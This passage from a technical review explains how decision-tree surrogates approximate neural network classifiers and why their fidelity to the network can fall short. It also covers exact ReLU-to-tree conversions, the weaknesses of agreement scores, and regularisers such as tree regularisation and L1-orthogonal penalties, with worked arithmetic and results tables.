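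A second survey used blurred images on which the tree and an ordinary network disagreed. Participants sided with the tree in 52% of answers and with the network in 28%, although each model was right on 30% of the images. Wan and colleagues count this as an improvement in trust, but participants sided with the tree more often than it was right.

### Where the explanation stops

If a tree makes the final prediction, there is no gap between surrogate and model above the convolutional features. The path through a sparse oblique tree, or through a neural-backed tree with hard inference, is the actual calculation from the activations to the label. Soft inference in a neural-backed tree compares all the paths. If the original fully connected layers still make the prediction, the tree is a surrogate, and its fidelity to them still matters.

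Neither design explains the convolutional layers, which do most of the work of separating the classes. On MNIST, Hada and colleagues compare an oblique tree trained on pixels, which had 75 nodes and an error of 5.69%, with one trained on LeNet-5's activations, which had 27 nodes and an error of 1.67%. The second tree is small and accurate because the layers below it have already separated the digits. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán can show which part of the image an activation depends on, but not what pattern it detects there. A method that converts the whole network exactly, as *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees (2025)* does, would include the convolutional layers in the tree.

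The convolutional layers also cannot yet adapt to a tree trained with TAO. A small change in the features usually leaves a hard tree's label unchanged, so the tree provides no gradient for training the layers below. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán listed joint training as future work in October 2025. *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees (2026)* calls TAO a state-of-the-art method for oblique trees but notes that it does not train end to end.

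The L1 penalty simplifies the sparse oblique tree without changing the network, so a hospital could use such a tree to study the network it already has. The tree supervision loss does change the network, as do penalties that favour networks a small tree can approximate. A hospital with 100 kinds of scan could build a neural-backed tree from its existing network, but judging by the CIFAR-100 results, the tree would be about 14 points less accurate unless the hospital retrained the network with the loss.

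## Why a tree can disagree with the network, and what agreement scores miss

A surrogate tree can learn from thousands of a network's predictions and still fail to reproduce them. A larger tree reduces part of the disagreement, and more training samples reduce another part. The rest remains however large the tree is, because its input features leave out information that the network uses.

### Straight cuts and slanted boundaries

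Suppose a network has two filters with activations *x*₁ and *x*₂ between 0 and 1, and outputs "yes" when *x*₁ + *x*₂ is more than 1. On a plot of the two activations, the boundary between "yes" and "no" is a diagonal line across a square. An ordinary tree tests one activation at a time, so it can only cut the square vertically or horizontally. Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg, in *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees*, point out that such trees divide the inputs into boxes, while trees with oblique tests can form regions with slanted sides.

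A tree of boxes can approximate the diagonal with a staircase. It first cuts the square into *n* vertical strips of width 1/*n*, then makes one horizontal cut in each strip, answering "yes" above the cut and "no" below it. Across one strip, the diagonal falls by 1/*n*, and the best height for the cut is halfway down this drop. The tree and the network then disagree on two small triangles in each strip, one on either side of its centre. Each triangle has a width and a height of 1/(2*n*), so

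disagreement in one strip = 2 × ½ × 1/(2*n*) × 1/(2*n*) = 1/(4*n*²)

disagreement in *n* strips = *n* × 1/(4*n*²) = 1/(4*n*)

If the inputs are spread evenly over the square, this area is also the share of inputs on which the two disagree. Reducing it to 1% takes 25 strips, or 50 leaves and 49 tests. Reducing it to 0.5% takes 100 leaves. An oblique tree needs only one test. *ODTE* (2024) calls this growth of ordinary trees the ladder effect.

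Real inputs are not spread evenly, so a small tree can match a network that has few borderline cases. All the disagreements lie where *x*₁ + *x*₂ is within 1/(2*n*) of 1. With two strips, these are sums between 0.75 and 1.25. If no image falls in this band, a tree with four leaves agrees with the network on every image.

More filters make the problem much worse. If the network adds up ten activations, and the tree divides nine of them into 25 intervals each before cutting the tenth, it has 25⁹ columns, or nearly four trillion. A better layout would need fewer, but there is a limit. O'Donnell, Saks and colleagues (2005), in *Every decision tree has an influential variable*, prove an inequality that connects the number of variables a tree reads with how much each variable matters. Take a network with 513 on/off filters, one more than the top layer of VGG-16 so that there are no ties. Each filter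 is on half the time, independently of the others, and the network answers "yes" if most of them are on. A single filter decides the answer only when the other 512 split evenly, which has a probability of about 0.035. For this network, the inequality becomes

2 × fidelity − 1 ≤ 0.035 × average number of tests per input

A fidelity of 95% therefore requires more than 25 tests on average, and a tree ten levels deep cannot exceed about 68% fidelity. Even these limits are loose, since a tree that tested any 25 filters and predicted their majority would match the full vote only about 57% of the time.

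Real filters depend on one another and differ in importance. If a few of them carry most of the evidence for a class, a short tree may be enough. Hada and colleagues' results with sparse oblique trees suggest that this is partly true of VGG-16. The vote illustrates the opposite case, in which the evidence is spread thinly across many filters.

The depth of the network may matter too. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) fitted simple models to the behaviour of fully connected networks around single inputs. Ordinary trees stopped improving, or got worse, once the network had more than two or three layers. Trees with soft, weighted splits did better on these deeper networks.

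### Exact trees

At least for networks that use ReLU, there is a tree that never disagrees with the network. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) shows how to construct one for both convolutional and fully connected networks. The tree tests whether the input to each ReLU is positive, one ReLU at a time. In the first layer, each of these inputs is a weighted sum of the pixels. Once a path has tested every ReLU in the first layer, the inputs to the second layer are also weighted sums of the pixels, with weights that depend on the path. A path that reaches a leaf has tested every ReLU, so the leaf holds one weighted sum that gives the network's exact output.

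The difficulty is the tree's size, because every ReLU doubles the number of branches, so *k* of them give up to 2ᵏ leaves. Aytekin notes that a first layer with 64 filters produces at least 2⁶⁴ branches, or about 18 quintillion. This counts each filter only once, but a convolutional filter makes a separate decision at every position. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, 64 filters make about 3.2 million decisions. Max pooling adds more tests, because the tree compares pairs of values to find the largest in each block, and a two-by-two block has six pairs.

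Many of the branches are impossible, and removing them can make a small network's tree much smaller. Aytekin trained a small network to compute *y* = *x*², and its full tree had 16 leaves. One path established that *x* was below −1.16 and then tested whether it was below 0.32, which it had to be. Removing such redundant tests left five leaves, each with a straight line that approximates the curve over one interval. This tree is readable, and its thresholds are not symmetrical around zero, which shows that the network had not learned that *x* and −*x* have the same square.

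*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* introduces a faster method, RENTT, which builds only the branches that training inputs reach. If its time and memory use keep growing as they did on smaller networks, RENTT would convert a network with 10,000 hidden neurons in 3 to 30 minutes, using 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory. The exact method from *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) would need about 6 × 10⁴⁹ years. The timed experiments used small fully connected networks and tabular data, and image tasks may still be too large, according to the paper.

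If the tree skips the unused branches, it has no branch for a new image whose combination of ReLU states never occurred in training, and must add one. With millions of ReLUs, almost every photograph may have its own combination. The tree would then resemble a lookup table, like the leaves of the gradient-based trees.

A person also cannot read the tests, because each one combines many pixels at once. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* acknowledges that the interpretability of its trees is "theoretical in nature" without further simplification, and reduces the trees to an importance score for each input feature.

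In practice, a readable tree for an image network has to be an approximation. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes fidelity measured on a sample from a guarantee that two models agree on every possible input. Such a guarantee is hard to check even without a neural network. Deciding whether one tree is equivalent to a given collection of trees is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

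### Information that the tree never receives

A surrogate tree over filters usually receives a summary of each feature map, such as its average or an on/off value. Suppose 100 photographs have the same on/off values for every filter, and the network labels 70 of them "street" and 30 "forest". All 100 must end up in the same leaf, so any tree will disagree with the network on at least 30 of them, however deep it is and however much data it is trained on.

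Averaging discards position in the same way. A two-by-two feature map with a 4 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere has the same average as one with the 4 in the bottom right. The fully connected layers of VGG-16 have a separate weight for each position, so they can treat the two maps differently, while a tree over averages receives the same input for both. ResNet50 averages its own feature maps before the last layer, so a tree over those averages loses no information that the last layer uses.

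Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, measured how well simple rules over thresholded activations can describe each layer. They took one neuron at a time and looked for a rule that predicts, from the layer below, whether the neuron is above its threshold. Like Trepan's tests, the rules require at least *M* of *N* conditions to hold. The search minimises

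error + β × complexity

A rule's error is the share of inputs on which it gets the neuron's state wrong. Its complexity depends on its length when written out in full. For example, "at least two of A, B and C" becomes "A and B, or A and C, or B and C", which has six terms. Odense and d'Avila Garcez take the logarithm of this length and scale it between 0 and 1. To keep the search short, they rank a neuron's inputs by the size of their weights and consider only rules that use the top *N*.

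One neuron in the first layer of a clothing classifier shows the trade-off. A rule requiring 5 of 13 conditions had an error of 2.5%, a rule requiring 3 of 4 had 4.3%, and a single condition had 13%. (The paper prints these figures as 0.025%, 0.043% and 0.13%, but they appear to be fractions. It gives the error for another network's last layer in the same way, as 0.013%, while its table implies about 1.3%.)

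They then compared the layers of a small MNIST network with two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer of 128 units and an output layer. They gave each layer's rules the network's real activations as input, so that mistakes could not accumulate between layers. In the inner layers, making the rules more complex reduced the error only up to a point. The 128-unit layer was the hardest to describe. Odense and d'Avila Garcez think that many of its inputs individually matter too little to be included in a rule but have a large effect together, as in the vote of 513 filters.

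Part of the remaining error may occur because the search misses better rules. On small fully connected networks, a slower method that finds the best possible rules did somewhat better at similar complexity, with 93.4% accuracy against 90.3% in one case.

The output layer was much easier to describe. The table shows how often the rules matched the network's outputs, with and without a penalty on complexity.

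| Images | Complexity, no penalty | Match (%) | Complexity, β = 0.1 | Match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.03 | 100 | 0.024 | 99.9 |
| MNIST digits | 0.70 | 99.6 | 0.06 | 98.7 |
| Clothing | 0.28 | 99.3 | 0.06 | 98.8 |

On MNIST, the penalty made the rules far simpler, with a loss of less than one point. This supports starting from the top of the network, as most tree methods do. The figures are good, but they look closer to perfect than they are, because each rule predicts only whether one output is on or off. With ten classes, each output is probably on for about a tenth of the images, so a rule that always predicted "off" would be right about 90% of the time.

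How a network is built and trained also affects how well rules can describe it. Replacing ReLU with tanh, which levels off at high and low values, allowed much simpler rules to describe the first three layers with about the same minimum error. In a third network, the lower layers learned to reconstruct images before the output layer learned to classify them. No rule, however complex, described that network's output layer accurately.

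### Too few samples in the deep branches

Splitting 60,000 images evenly over ten levels leaves about 59 in each leaf, and real splits are rarely even, so some leaves get fewer. A test chosen from a few dozen images may reflect chance. Trepan addresses this by generating extra inputs for the network to label, but it draws each feature separately and so ignores how features are related.

Bastani, Kim and Bastani use active sampling, which preserves some of these connections. Their algorithm first fits a mixture of Gaussians, which are bell-shaped clouds of points, to the training inputs. Within each cloud the features are independent, but the clouds have different centres, so one might have high values for both wheels and windscreens, and another low values for both.

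The path to a node restricts the values of some features, for example requiring a wheel activation above 5 and a beak activation of at most 1. The algorithm calculates how much of each cloud lies within these limits and picks a cloud at random with probability proportional to that amount. It then draws a value for each feature from the part of its bell curve that the path allows. The network labels the new inputs, and the algorithm chooses the split that best separates the labels. Every node gets a fresh sample, so the deep branches have as much data as the root.

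Bastani and colleagues prove that, as the number of samples grows, their tree approaches the one that the greedy algorithm would build with unlimited data. That tree can still be poor, because the greedy algorithm never revises its early splits and each split tests only one feature. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* suggests giving a network's labels to solvers that search for the best tree of a given size. This would address the problem of early splits, but each split would still test only one feature.

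Artificial inputs can also be impossible. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, added Gaussian noise to records from a census dataset, and about 73% of the results broke physical constraints. Most had a negative capital gain or capital loss. Preserving the correlations between features made no difference. Capital gain and capital loss are both zero for most people, and noise makes a zero value negative half the time, so at least one of the two is negative in about three quarters of cases.

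Filter activations have the same lower limit, since ReLU removes negative values, and many filters are inactive on any one image. If 20 filters are at zero, independent noise gives at least one of them a negative value in all but about one case in a million. Bastani and colleagues sample from fitted bell curves instead of adding noise to real inputs, but a curve centred near zero also produces negative values. Even without them, the samples may combine activations that no photograph would produce. The tree could then use up branches matching the network's outputs on inputs that never occur.

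### Small changes near the root

Two features with almost equal gains, like the "wheel" and "windscreen" filters, can swap places at the root and change the whole tree. The random error in the difference between their gains shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so if the difference is ten times smaller, it takes a hundred times as many samples to tell which feature is better.

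Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, stabilise surrogate trees by generating extra inputs at each node. Their algorithm stops when a statistical test indicates that a new sample would probably lead to the same split, or when it reaches a fixed limit. They applied it 100 times to the same random forest, a model that combines many trees, using simulated data with five features. The surrogate trees had five layers and agreed with random forests on about 95% of inputs on average. Raising the limit from 10,000 samples per node to a million did not noticeably improve agreement, but all 100 trees had the same structure only with the higher limit.

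Another experiment used a depression questionnaire with 88 questions and data from 836 patients. Even with up to 500,000 artificial inputs per split, only 86 of 100 trees had the same structure. Neither experiment involved a neural network, although the method for choosing splits works with any model that can label new inputs.

Whether this instability matters depends on what the tree is for. Zhou and colleagues argue that if the tree replaces the original model, its path explains the prediction even if chance helped determine the structure. If the tree is meant to explain another model, its structure should be reproducible. Otherwise, a reader may learn more about the sample than about the model.

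### High scores from trivial trees

Fidelity can be high even when a tree explains nothing. If a network answers "no" on 90% of images, a tree with a single leaf that always answers "no" has a fidelity of 90%. Burger suggests scoring a surrogate by how much it improves on a simple reference model:

skill = 1 − (surrogate's disagreement / reference's disagreement)

Burger measures disagreement by the squared difference between predicted probabilities, but the formula also works for labels. With the constant tree as the reference, a fidelity of 90% gives a skill of 0, 95% gives 0.5, and 99% gives 0.9. A tree with 95% fidelity could still miss half the images the network labels "yes", so fidelity for each class is also worth reporting.

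Comparing the tree's accuracy with the network's is even less informative. Images that only the network gets right cancel out images that only the tree gets right, so the difference in accuracy is only a lower bound on how often the two disagree, as ERIC's rules for road scenes showed.

### Close copies that lose the network's advantage

A surrogate may match most of a network's output and still miss what makes the network better than a simpler model. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a small fully connected network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear model to the network's predictions. The scores below are R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

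| Model | R² on the real costs |
|---|---|
| Network | 0.87 |
| Linear model fitted to the real costs | 0.78 |
| Linear model fitted to the network | 0.67 |

The surrogate had a high R² (0.92) against the network's predictions, but it predicted the real costs worse than a linear model built without the network.

Part of this result is unavoidable. A linear model fitted directly to the costs has the smallest squared error of any linear model on its training data, so a linear copy of the network cannot beat it there. The size of the shortfall is more notable. The same limit doesn't apply to trees built by greedy algorithms, which rarely find the best tree. Trepan's trees, which learned from a network, were more accurate than C4.5 trees trained on the true labels.

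The shortfall matters if someone uses the surrogate to find out why the network predicts costs so well, because the explanation would be in the part of the network's behaviour that the surrogate does not reproduce.

Eshbaugh's second experiment used house prices and trained the network and its surrogate on areas in the middle 80% of incomes. On similar areas, the surrogate matched the network with an R² of about 0.65, and its prediction error was larger than the network's (0.72 against 0.52). In the richest tenth, R² was almost the same, but the surrogate had the smaller error (0.84 against 0.93). In the poorest tenth, R² fell to 0.29. A fidelity score from one group therefore may not hold for another, and even where it does, it doesn't show whether the network is still reliable.

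### The choice of test inputs

Fidelity is an average over the test inputs, so it depends on which inputs are used. Burger demonstrates this with surrogates that each describe a small neural network around a single point. The network separated two classes of points on a plane, and Burger chose 50 locations where its output was almost evenly split between them. Around each location, Burger fitted a logistic model, which has a straight boundary, to 3,000 random points and tested it on 4,500 others.

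| Distance from the chosen location | Share of test points | Mean squared disagreement | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| Above 0.7 | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All points | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

The surrogates were worst near the locations they were supposed to explain. Few test points were that close, so this had little effect on the overall score. A tree for an image classifier could have the same weakness. If most test photographs are easy, its fidelity score will mainly reflect those, but people may most want an explanation when the network is unsure.

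Burger's work also shows that explanations can change while agreement barely changes. In another experiment, linear surrogates described a random forest's predictions for 250 people in the census data. Burger shuffled features among the samples used to fit each surrogate, which broke the connections between features. The feature with the largest weight changed in 16% to 20% of cases, compared with 8% when Burger only drew a new sample. The average disagreement with the forest stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066, so a reader could not have told from the score that the main reason had changed.

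Eshbaugh and Burger test linear or logistic surrogates on synthetic or tabular data. Neither tests trees or convolutional networks. The arithmetic of averages applies to any surrogate, but the size of these effects for trees over image filters is unknown.

A tree that agrees with the network on every test image may still rely on different features. Suppose every test photograph of a ship includes water. A network that responds to water and a tree that tests for a hull could agree on all of them, then give different labels to a ship in a dry dock. If a tree and a network agree on all of 1,000 randomly chosen images, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 0.3% of images from the same source, but this bound doesn't apply to images from other sources.

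Odense and d'Avila Garcez made 1,000 adversarial images for their convolutional MNIST network, with small changes designed to cause mistakes. The network got all of them wrong, but when they replaced its output layer with their most complex rules, it got 376 right. They present this as a sign that rules might be harder to fool. However, each correct answer is also a disagreement with the original network, so the rules failed to describe it on at least 37.6% of these images, although they had matched 99.6% of its individual outputs on ordinary ones.

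### Checks for a sound test

A tree's fidelity should first be compared with that of a constant tree, which always gives the network's most common label. Reporting the tree's skill (its improvement over this baseline) and its fidelity for each class, alongside its overall fidelity, would show whether it has captured more than how common each class is.

If a network is 95% accurate, a perfect classifier would have a fidelity of 95% without having learned anything from the network. The surrogate should therefore be compared with a second tree, trained on the true labels with the same algorithm, features, images and size limit. The comparison is most informative on the images that the network gets wrong. Suppose the network makes 50 errors on 1,000 test images. If the surrogate reproduces 30 of them and the label-trained tree reproduces 10, the surrogate has picked up something specific to this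 network. If both trees reproduce 10, the surrogate has probably learned only the task.

Changing a filter's activation tests the tree's reasons more directly. A researcher can take a filter on an image's path through the tree, replace its feature map with one from another image, and rerun the rest of the network. The tree's prediction, either a new label or no change, can then be compared with the network's new output. Using a map from a real image keeps each filter's values realistic, though the combination may still be unusual. Most single changes probably won't alter the label, so a tree that always predicted "no change" would score well. To avoid this, the score should count only cases in which the tree or the network changes its label. Changing the same number of randomly chosen filters would provide a baseline. Unlike the contribution scores for gradient-based trees, this test doesn't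 depend on a formula for dividing up the network's output.

The test set should include images that separate features that normally occur together, such as ships without water or cars without roads. It should also include images for which the network's two highest scores are close. Fidelity should be reported separately for each group, because many easy photographs would hide a failure on the others.

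Finally, researchers should repeat the whole procedure. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (2023) compares how trees trained on slightly different data group the same inputs, and reports the range in the number of leaves. One way to compare groupings is the Rand index, the share of input pairs that both trees group together or both separate. If one tree groups four images as {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and another groups them as {1, 2, 3} and {4}, they agree on three of the six pairs, so the index is 0.5.

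Growing several trees for the same network shows how much the tree algorithm's results vary. Retraining the network and growing new trees adds the variation between networks, which a regulariser might change. If trees for the same network differ as much as trees for different networks, a difference between two trees is not evidence of a difference between the networks.

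## Regularisers that make the network's decision boundary easier for a tree

A small tree whose tests each use one feature cannot closely follow a slanted or curved decision boundary, and a tree large enough to follow it may be too large to read. Another option is to change the boundary. Many sets of weights fit the training data about equally well, and some may produce a boundary that a small tree can follow. A regulariser can steer training towards those weights.

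Researchers have mainly tried tree regularisation, which penalises the length of the surrogate tree, and L1-orthogonal regularisation, which penalises the network's weights. The experiments used small fully connected networks and recurrent networks, but no convolutional ones, and almost all the data were tables or time series.

### Penalising the length of the tree

In the standard set-up, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes, the network stays fixed, and the surrogate tree is chosen to minimise its disagreement with the network plus a penalty on its own size. In *Beyond Sparsity*, Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) put the penalty on tree size in the network's training loss instead. Their regulariser, Ω(*W*), is the average path length of a surrogate tree for the network with weights *W*. To compute it, they fit an ordinary decision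 tree to the network's labels for a set of training inputs, prune branches that do not improve its predictions on separate data, and average the number of tests each input passes through before it reaches a leaf.

One tree from the experiments has three tests. Of 5,000 inputs, 2,546 reach a leaf after the first test, 1,744 after the second and 710 after the third, so

average path length = (2,546 × 1 + 1,744 × 2 + 710 × 3) / 5,000 = 1.63

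Wu and colleagues chose this measure because a person working out a prediction by hand has to go through exactly these tests. Penalising the total number of nodes would count against a tree that has one long branch for a few unusual inputs, even if most predictions take only two or three tests. In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2021) also tried penalising the number of nodes. As they strengthened that penalty, the networks tended to jump straight from complex and accurate to simple and inaccurate.

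The penalty Ω does not measure how often the tree and the network disagree. The method relies on the tree-fitting step to keep the tree close to the network. But in the 2021 paper's time-series experiments, every leaf had to hold at least 1,000 examples, so the tree could not represent exceptions covering fewer examples. A network can therefore have a low penalty even when its short tree misses part of the network's behaviour.

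### Estimating the length with a second network

Gradient descent uses the slope of the path length Ω with respect to each weight. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves every label as it was, and the same labels give the same tree, so Ω doesn't change. Occasionally a label flips and Ω jumps. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere, and gradient descent can't use it to reduce Ω.

Wu and colleagues solve this with a second, smaller network that takes the first network's weights as input and estimates the average path length. Its output varies smoothly, so it has a useful gradient. If recent trees became shorter as a certain weight fell, the estimator can learn this and push the weight down further. To train it, they collect weight vectors *W*ⱼ, build the tree for each one, measure its true path length Ω(*W*ⱼ), and minimise

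Σ (Ω(*W*ⱼ) − Ω̂(*W*ⱼ, ξ))² + ε‖ξ‖²

Here Ω̂ is the estimate, ξ holds the estimator's own weights, and the last term keeps those weights small. The sum typically covers 50 weight vectors for toy problems and 100 for real data.

Most of the vectors come from the training run, since every update produces a new one. There are too few at the start, so Wu and colleagues add random weights and weights from unregularised networks with different starting points. Later, the early vectors no longer resemble the network's current weights, so Wu and colleagues retrain the estimator at intervals, using only vectors from recent epochs (passes through the training data).

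They say the method applies to any network that can be trained by gradient descent, but applying it to large networks is a serious problem because the estimator takes every weight as an input. Their networks had at most a few hundred units. For VGG-16, which has 138 million weights, an estimator with a single layer of 25 units (the size they used for a toy problem) would need about 3.45 billion weights. Limiting the estimator's inputs to the weights of the fully connected layers would hardly help, since those layers hold about 90% of VGG-16's weights.

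### Results with a single tree

Wu and colleagues first demonstrated tree regularisation on 500 points in a square, with two classes separated by a parabola. They used a fully connected network that was deliberately too large for the task and flipped 10% of the labels near the parabola to encourage overfitting. No strength of L1 or L2 penalty gave both good predictions and a small tree. With tree regularisation, the predictions were still good and the network's boundary became a few horizontal and vertical segments, which a small tree can copy.

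The main experiments used recurrent networks on records of patients with sepsis or HIV, and on speech recordings. Wu and colleagues measured predictions by AUC, the probability that the network scores a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Among networks with short trees, those trained with tree regularisation generally had the highest AUC. On a synthetic task, they reached about 0.9 with an average path length of 10, while networks trained with L1 or L2 regularisation needed more than 25 to do as well. Speech was harder, and tree regularisation could cut the path length only from 60 to 30 before performance suffered too much. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that 30 tests are still too many to interpret.

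The trees agreed with their networks on 81% to 93% of test examples. Wu and colleagues do not report this agreement for networks trained without the penalty, so these figures can't show whether the penalty increased it.

They also do not compare the trees with a constant tree, which has no tests and gives every record the same answer, though this comparison could matter a great deal. Wu and colleagues print a tree for one sepsis outcome concerning the maximum dose of drugs that raise blood pressure. It has four tests but gives the same answer for 99,413 of the 100,852 records used to build it. A constant tree giving that answer would have fidelity within about 1.4 percentage points of the printed tree's on those records.

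A sepsis specialist who looked at the trees thought it sensible that one of them used measures of breathing to predict the need for a ventilator. Another tree predicted that some young patients without organ failure were likely to die, which led the researchers to ask what information was missing from the data. So a surrogate tree can draw attention to odd predictions, but the experiments did not test whether the network made those predictions on the same basis as the tree. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) makes the broader objection that approximating a network with a tree cannot explain how the network reaches its decisions.

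### A separate tree for each region

Doctors do not expect the same rules to apply to surgical and cardiac patients, so a single short tree may poorly describe a network that handles both. In *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) divide the inputs into regions in advance, preferably with an expert's help, and fit a separate tree to each.

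Penalising the sum of the path lengths did not work well. Training could reduce the sum by giving every input in an easy region the same label, while a difficult region stayed complex. Wu and colleagues therefore penalise only the region with the longest average path:

Ω(*W*) = max over regions *r* of APL(*r*)

where APL(*r*) is the average path length of the tree for region *r*. This caused a new problem, because two regions could take turns growing complex while the penalty fell on the other. Networks needed about 900 epochs to settle, nine times as many as with other regularisers. The solution was to replace the maximum with a function called sparsemax, which spreads the penalty over the few regions with the longest paths. If three regions have path lengths of 5.0, 4.6 and 2.0, sparsemax gives them weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

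The table shows results for a toy problem with five regions and only 250 noisy training points.

| Regulariser | Test accuracy (%) | Average path length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0 | 17.9 |
| L2 | 85.5 | 16.1 |
| One tree for all regions | 84.5 | 6.3 |
| Regional trees, sum | 91.7 | 10.1 |
| Regional trees, maximum | 92.9 | 8.1 |
| Regional trees, sparsemax | 93.1 | 8.2 |

The single tree had the shortest paths, but its network was 8 to 9 points less accurate than the best regional networks. The problem was designed with regional structure, which helps the regional method, although that method's networks also did well on real data when their trees were small.

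Training several estimators exposed weaknesses in the original method. Wu and colleagues report that even a single estimator was very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and that repeated runs often ended in different networks, "making tree regularization unreliable". They created extra training examples by mixing recent weight vectors, which reduced the estimator's mean squared error from 0.069 to 0.015. In a separate comparison, fixing the random choices inside the tree algorithm reduced the error from 0.116 to 0.024. They also pruned the trees, because the same labels could otherwise produce trees of different lengths.

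The regional trees agreed with their fully connected networks on 88% to 91% of examples in six datasets (bank marketing, telescope signals, incomes, wine, critical care and HIV). There are no agreement figures for unregularised networks, for either the regional trees or the single tree.

### The case against perfect fidelity

Wu and colleagues call 100% fidelity "actually undesirable", because a network that gave the same label as the tree for every input would add nothing to the tree. A network is worth keeping because it may do better on difficult inputs. They therefore want the network to agree with the tree most of the time and differ where the tree's tests are too crude. A user can run both and see where they agree. With a fidelity of 89%, the two would agree on 890 of 1,000 patients, and the other 110 would need more caution.

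This is a good argument for keeping the network, but it doesn't make the tree a better explanation. The tree gets the network's predictions wrong for those 110 patients, and those may well be the predictions that most need explaining.

With two possible labels, exactly one of the two models is right whenever they disagree, and it is not always the network. If the network is right for 80 of the 110 patients on whom they disagree and the tree for 30, the network is 5 percentage points more accurate overall. If each is right for 55, they are equally accurate.

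Even when fidelity is perfect, the network might still be useful for finding a better tree. On the sepsis data, Wu and colleagues found that, at moderate path lengths, trees copied from regularised networks made better predictions than CART trees trained on the true labels. A hospital could then use the copied tree without the network.

### Sparse weights at right angles

Schaaf and colleagues wanted the benefits of tree regularisation without building trees during training. Their penalty depends only on the network's weights, so gradient descent can use it directly.

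A neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the input features, and the line where this sum crosses a threshold is at right angles to the neuron's weight vector. With two features and weights of (0.8, 0.6), the line is slanted. With weights of (1, 0), the neuron ignores the second feature and the line is vertical, so a tree can reproduce it with one test. The first part of the penalty is the L1 penalty, which favours sparse weight vectors:

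Ω₁ = Σ ‖**W**ₗ‖₁

The sum runs over the layers, and ‖**W**ₗ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all the weights in layer *l*. On its own, this term would allow every neuron to depend on the same feature. The second part therefore encourages the weight vectors in each layer to be at right angles:

Ω_orth = Σ ‖**W**ₗᵀ**W**ₗ − **I**‖₁

Each column of **W**ₗ is one neuron's weight vector, so **W**ₗᵀ**W**ₗ contains the dot product of every pair of vectors. The matrix **I** has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The penalty is zero when every vector has length 1 and every pair is at right angles. The complete regulariser is λ₁Ω₁ + λ_orth Ω_orth, where λ₁ and λ_orth set the strengths of the two parts.

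A layer with two neurons and two input features shows why both are necessary.

| Weight vectors | Ω₁ | Ω_orth | Boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) | 2.8 | 1.92 | Slanted and nearly parallel |
| (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) | 2.8 | 0 | Slanted and at right angles |
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | Both vertical |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 | 0 | One vertical, one horizontal |

The last layer has the lowest value on both measures, and its boundaries suit a tree that tests one feature at a time. Schaaf and colleagues also tried a version of Ω_orth that replaces the sum of absolute values with the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squares), which gives more weight to large departures from a right angle.

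The penalty makes such boundaries more likely but cannot guarantee them, because later layers can combine the neurons. Suppose the last layer above feeds a neuron that adds its two outputs and outputs "yes" if the total is more than 1. For positive features, the network's boundary is then the diagonal *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 1, although each first-layer neuron uses only one feature. The L1 penalty also penalises the two weights in the second layer, but if the task depends on the sum of the features, removing either weight would make the network less accurate.

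### Fidelity with and without the penalty

Schaaf and colleagues compared the regularisers on eight datasets of 150 to 100,000 examples each, using fully connected networks with at most 100 neurons per layer. For each regulariser, they looked for the smallest tree among networks that predicted as well as an unregularised one, then measured fidelity over five random splits of the data. All figures are percentages.

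| Dataset | No regulariser | L1 only | L1-orthogonal | L1-orthogonal, Frobenius norm | Tree regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D parabola | 96 | 97 | 95 | 96 | 96 |
| Iris | 96 | 99 | 99 | 97 | 97 |
| Breast cancer | 93 | 93 | 95 | 93 | 95 |
| Pima diabetes | 86 | 87 | 90 | 88 | – |
| Titanic | 89 | 93 | 94 | 94 | – |
| Mushroom | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 | – |
| Adult income | 94 | 95 | 95 | 95 | – |
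| Diabetes | 81 | – | 92 | 97 | – |

Fidelity rose most on Diabetes, a set of 100,000 hospital records for predicting whether a patient will be readmitted. It went from 81% to 92%, or to 97% with the Frobenius norm. On Titanic, which records whether passengers survived, fidelity rose by 5 points. On Pima it rose by 4 or 2 points, depending on the norm, but the unregularised network's results had a standard deviation of 3 points. The penalty made no difference on Mushroom and little on the other datasets.

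The L1 penalty alone produced most of the fidelity gain on Titanic, and Schaaf and colleagues give no L1-only figure for Diabetes, so these results do not show that the orthogonal term improved fidelity much. Its effect on tree size was clearer. On Pima, Titanic and Mushroom, adding it to the L1 penalty made the trees' paths much shorter, with similar predictive performance.

On the parabola, L1-orthogonal regularisation gave short trees but rather inaccurate networks, and only tree regularisation gave both short trees and accurate predictions. Schaaf and colleagues suggest that L1-orthogonal regularisation did worse because two features offer few combinations to exploit, and because the penalty suits tasks whose boundaries are roughly parallel to the axes. A further reason is that the network's first layer had 100 neurons, whose weight vectors lie in a plane, where at most two non-zero vectors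 can be at right angles to each other.

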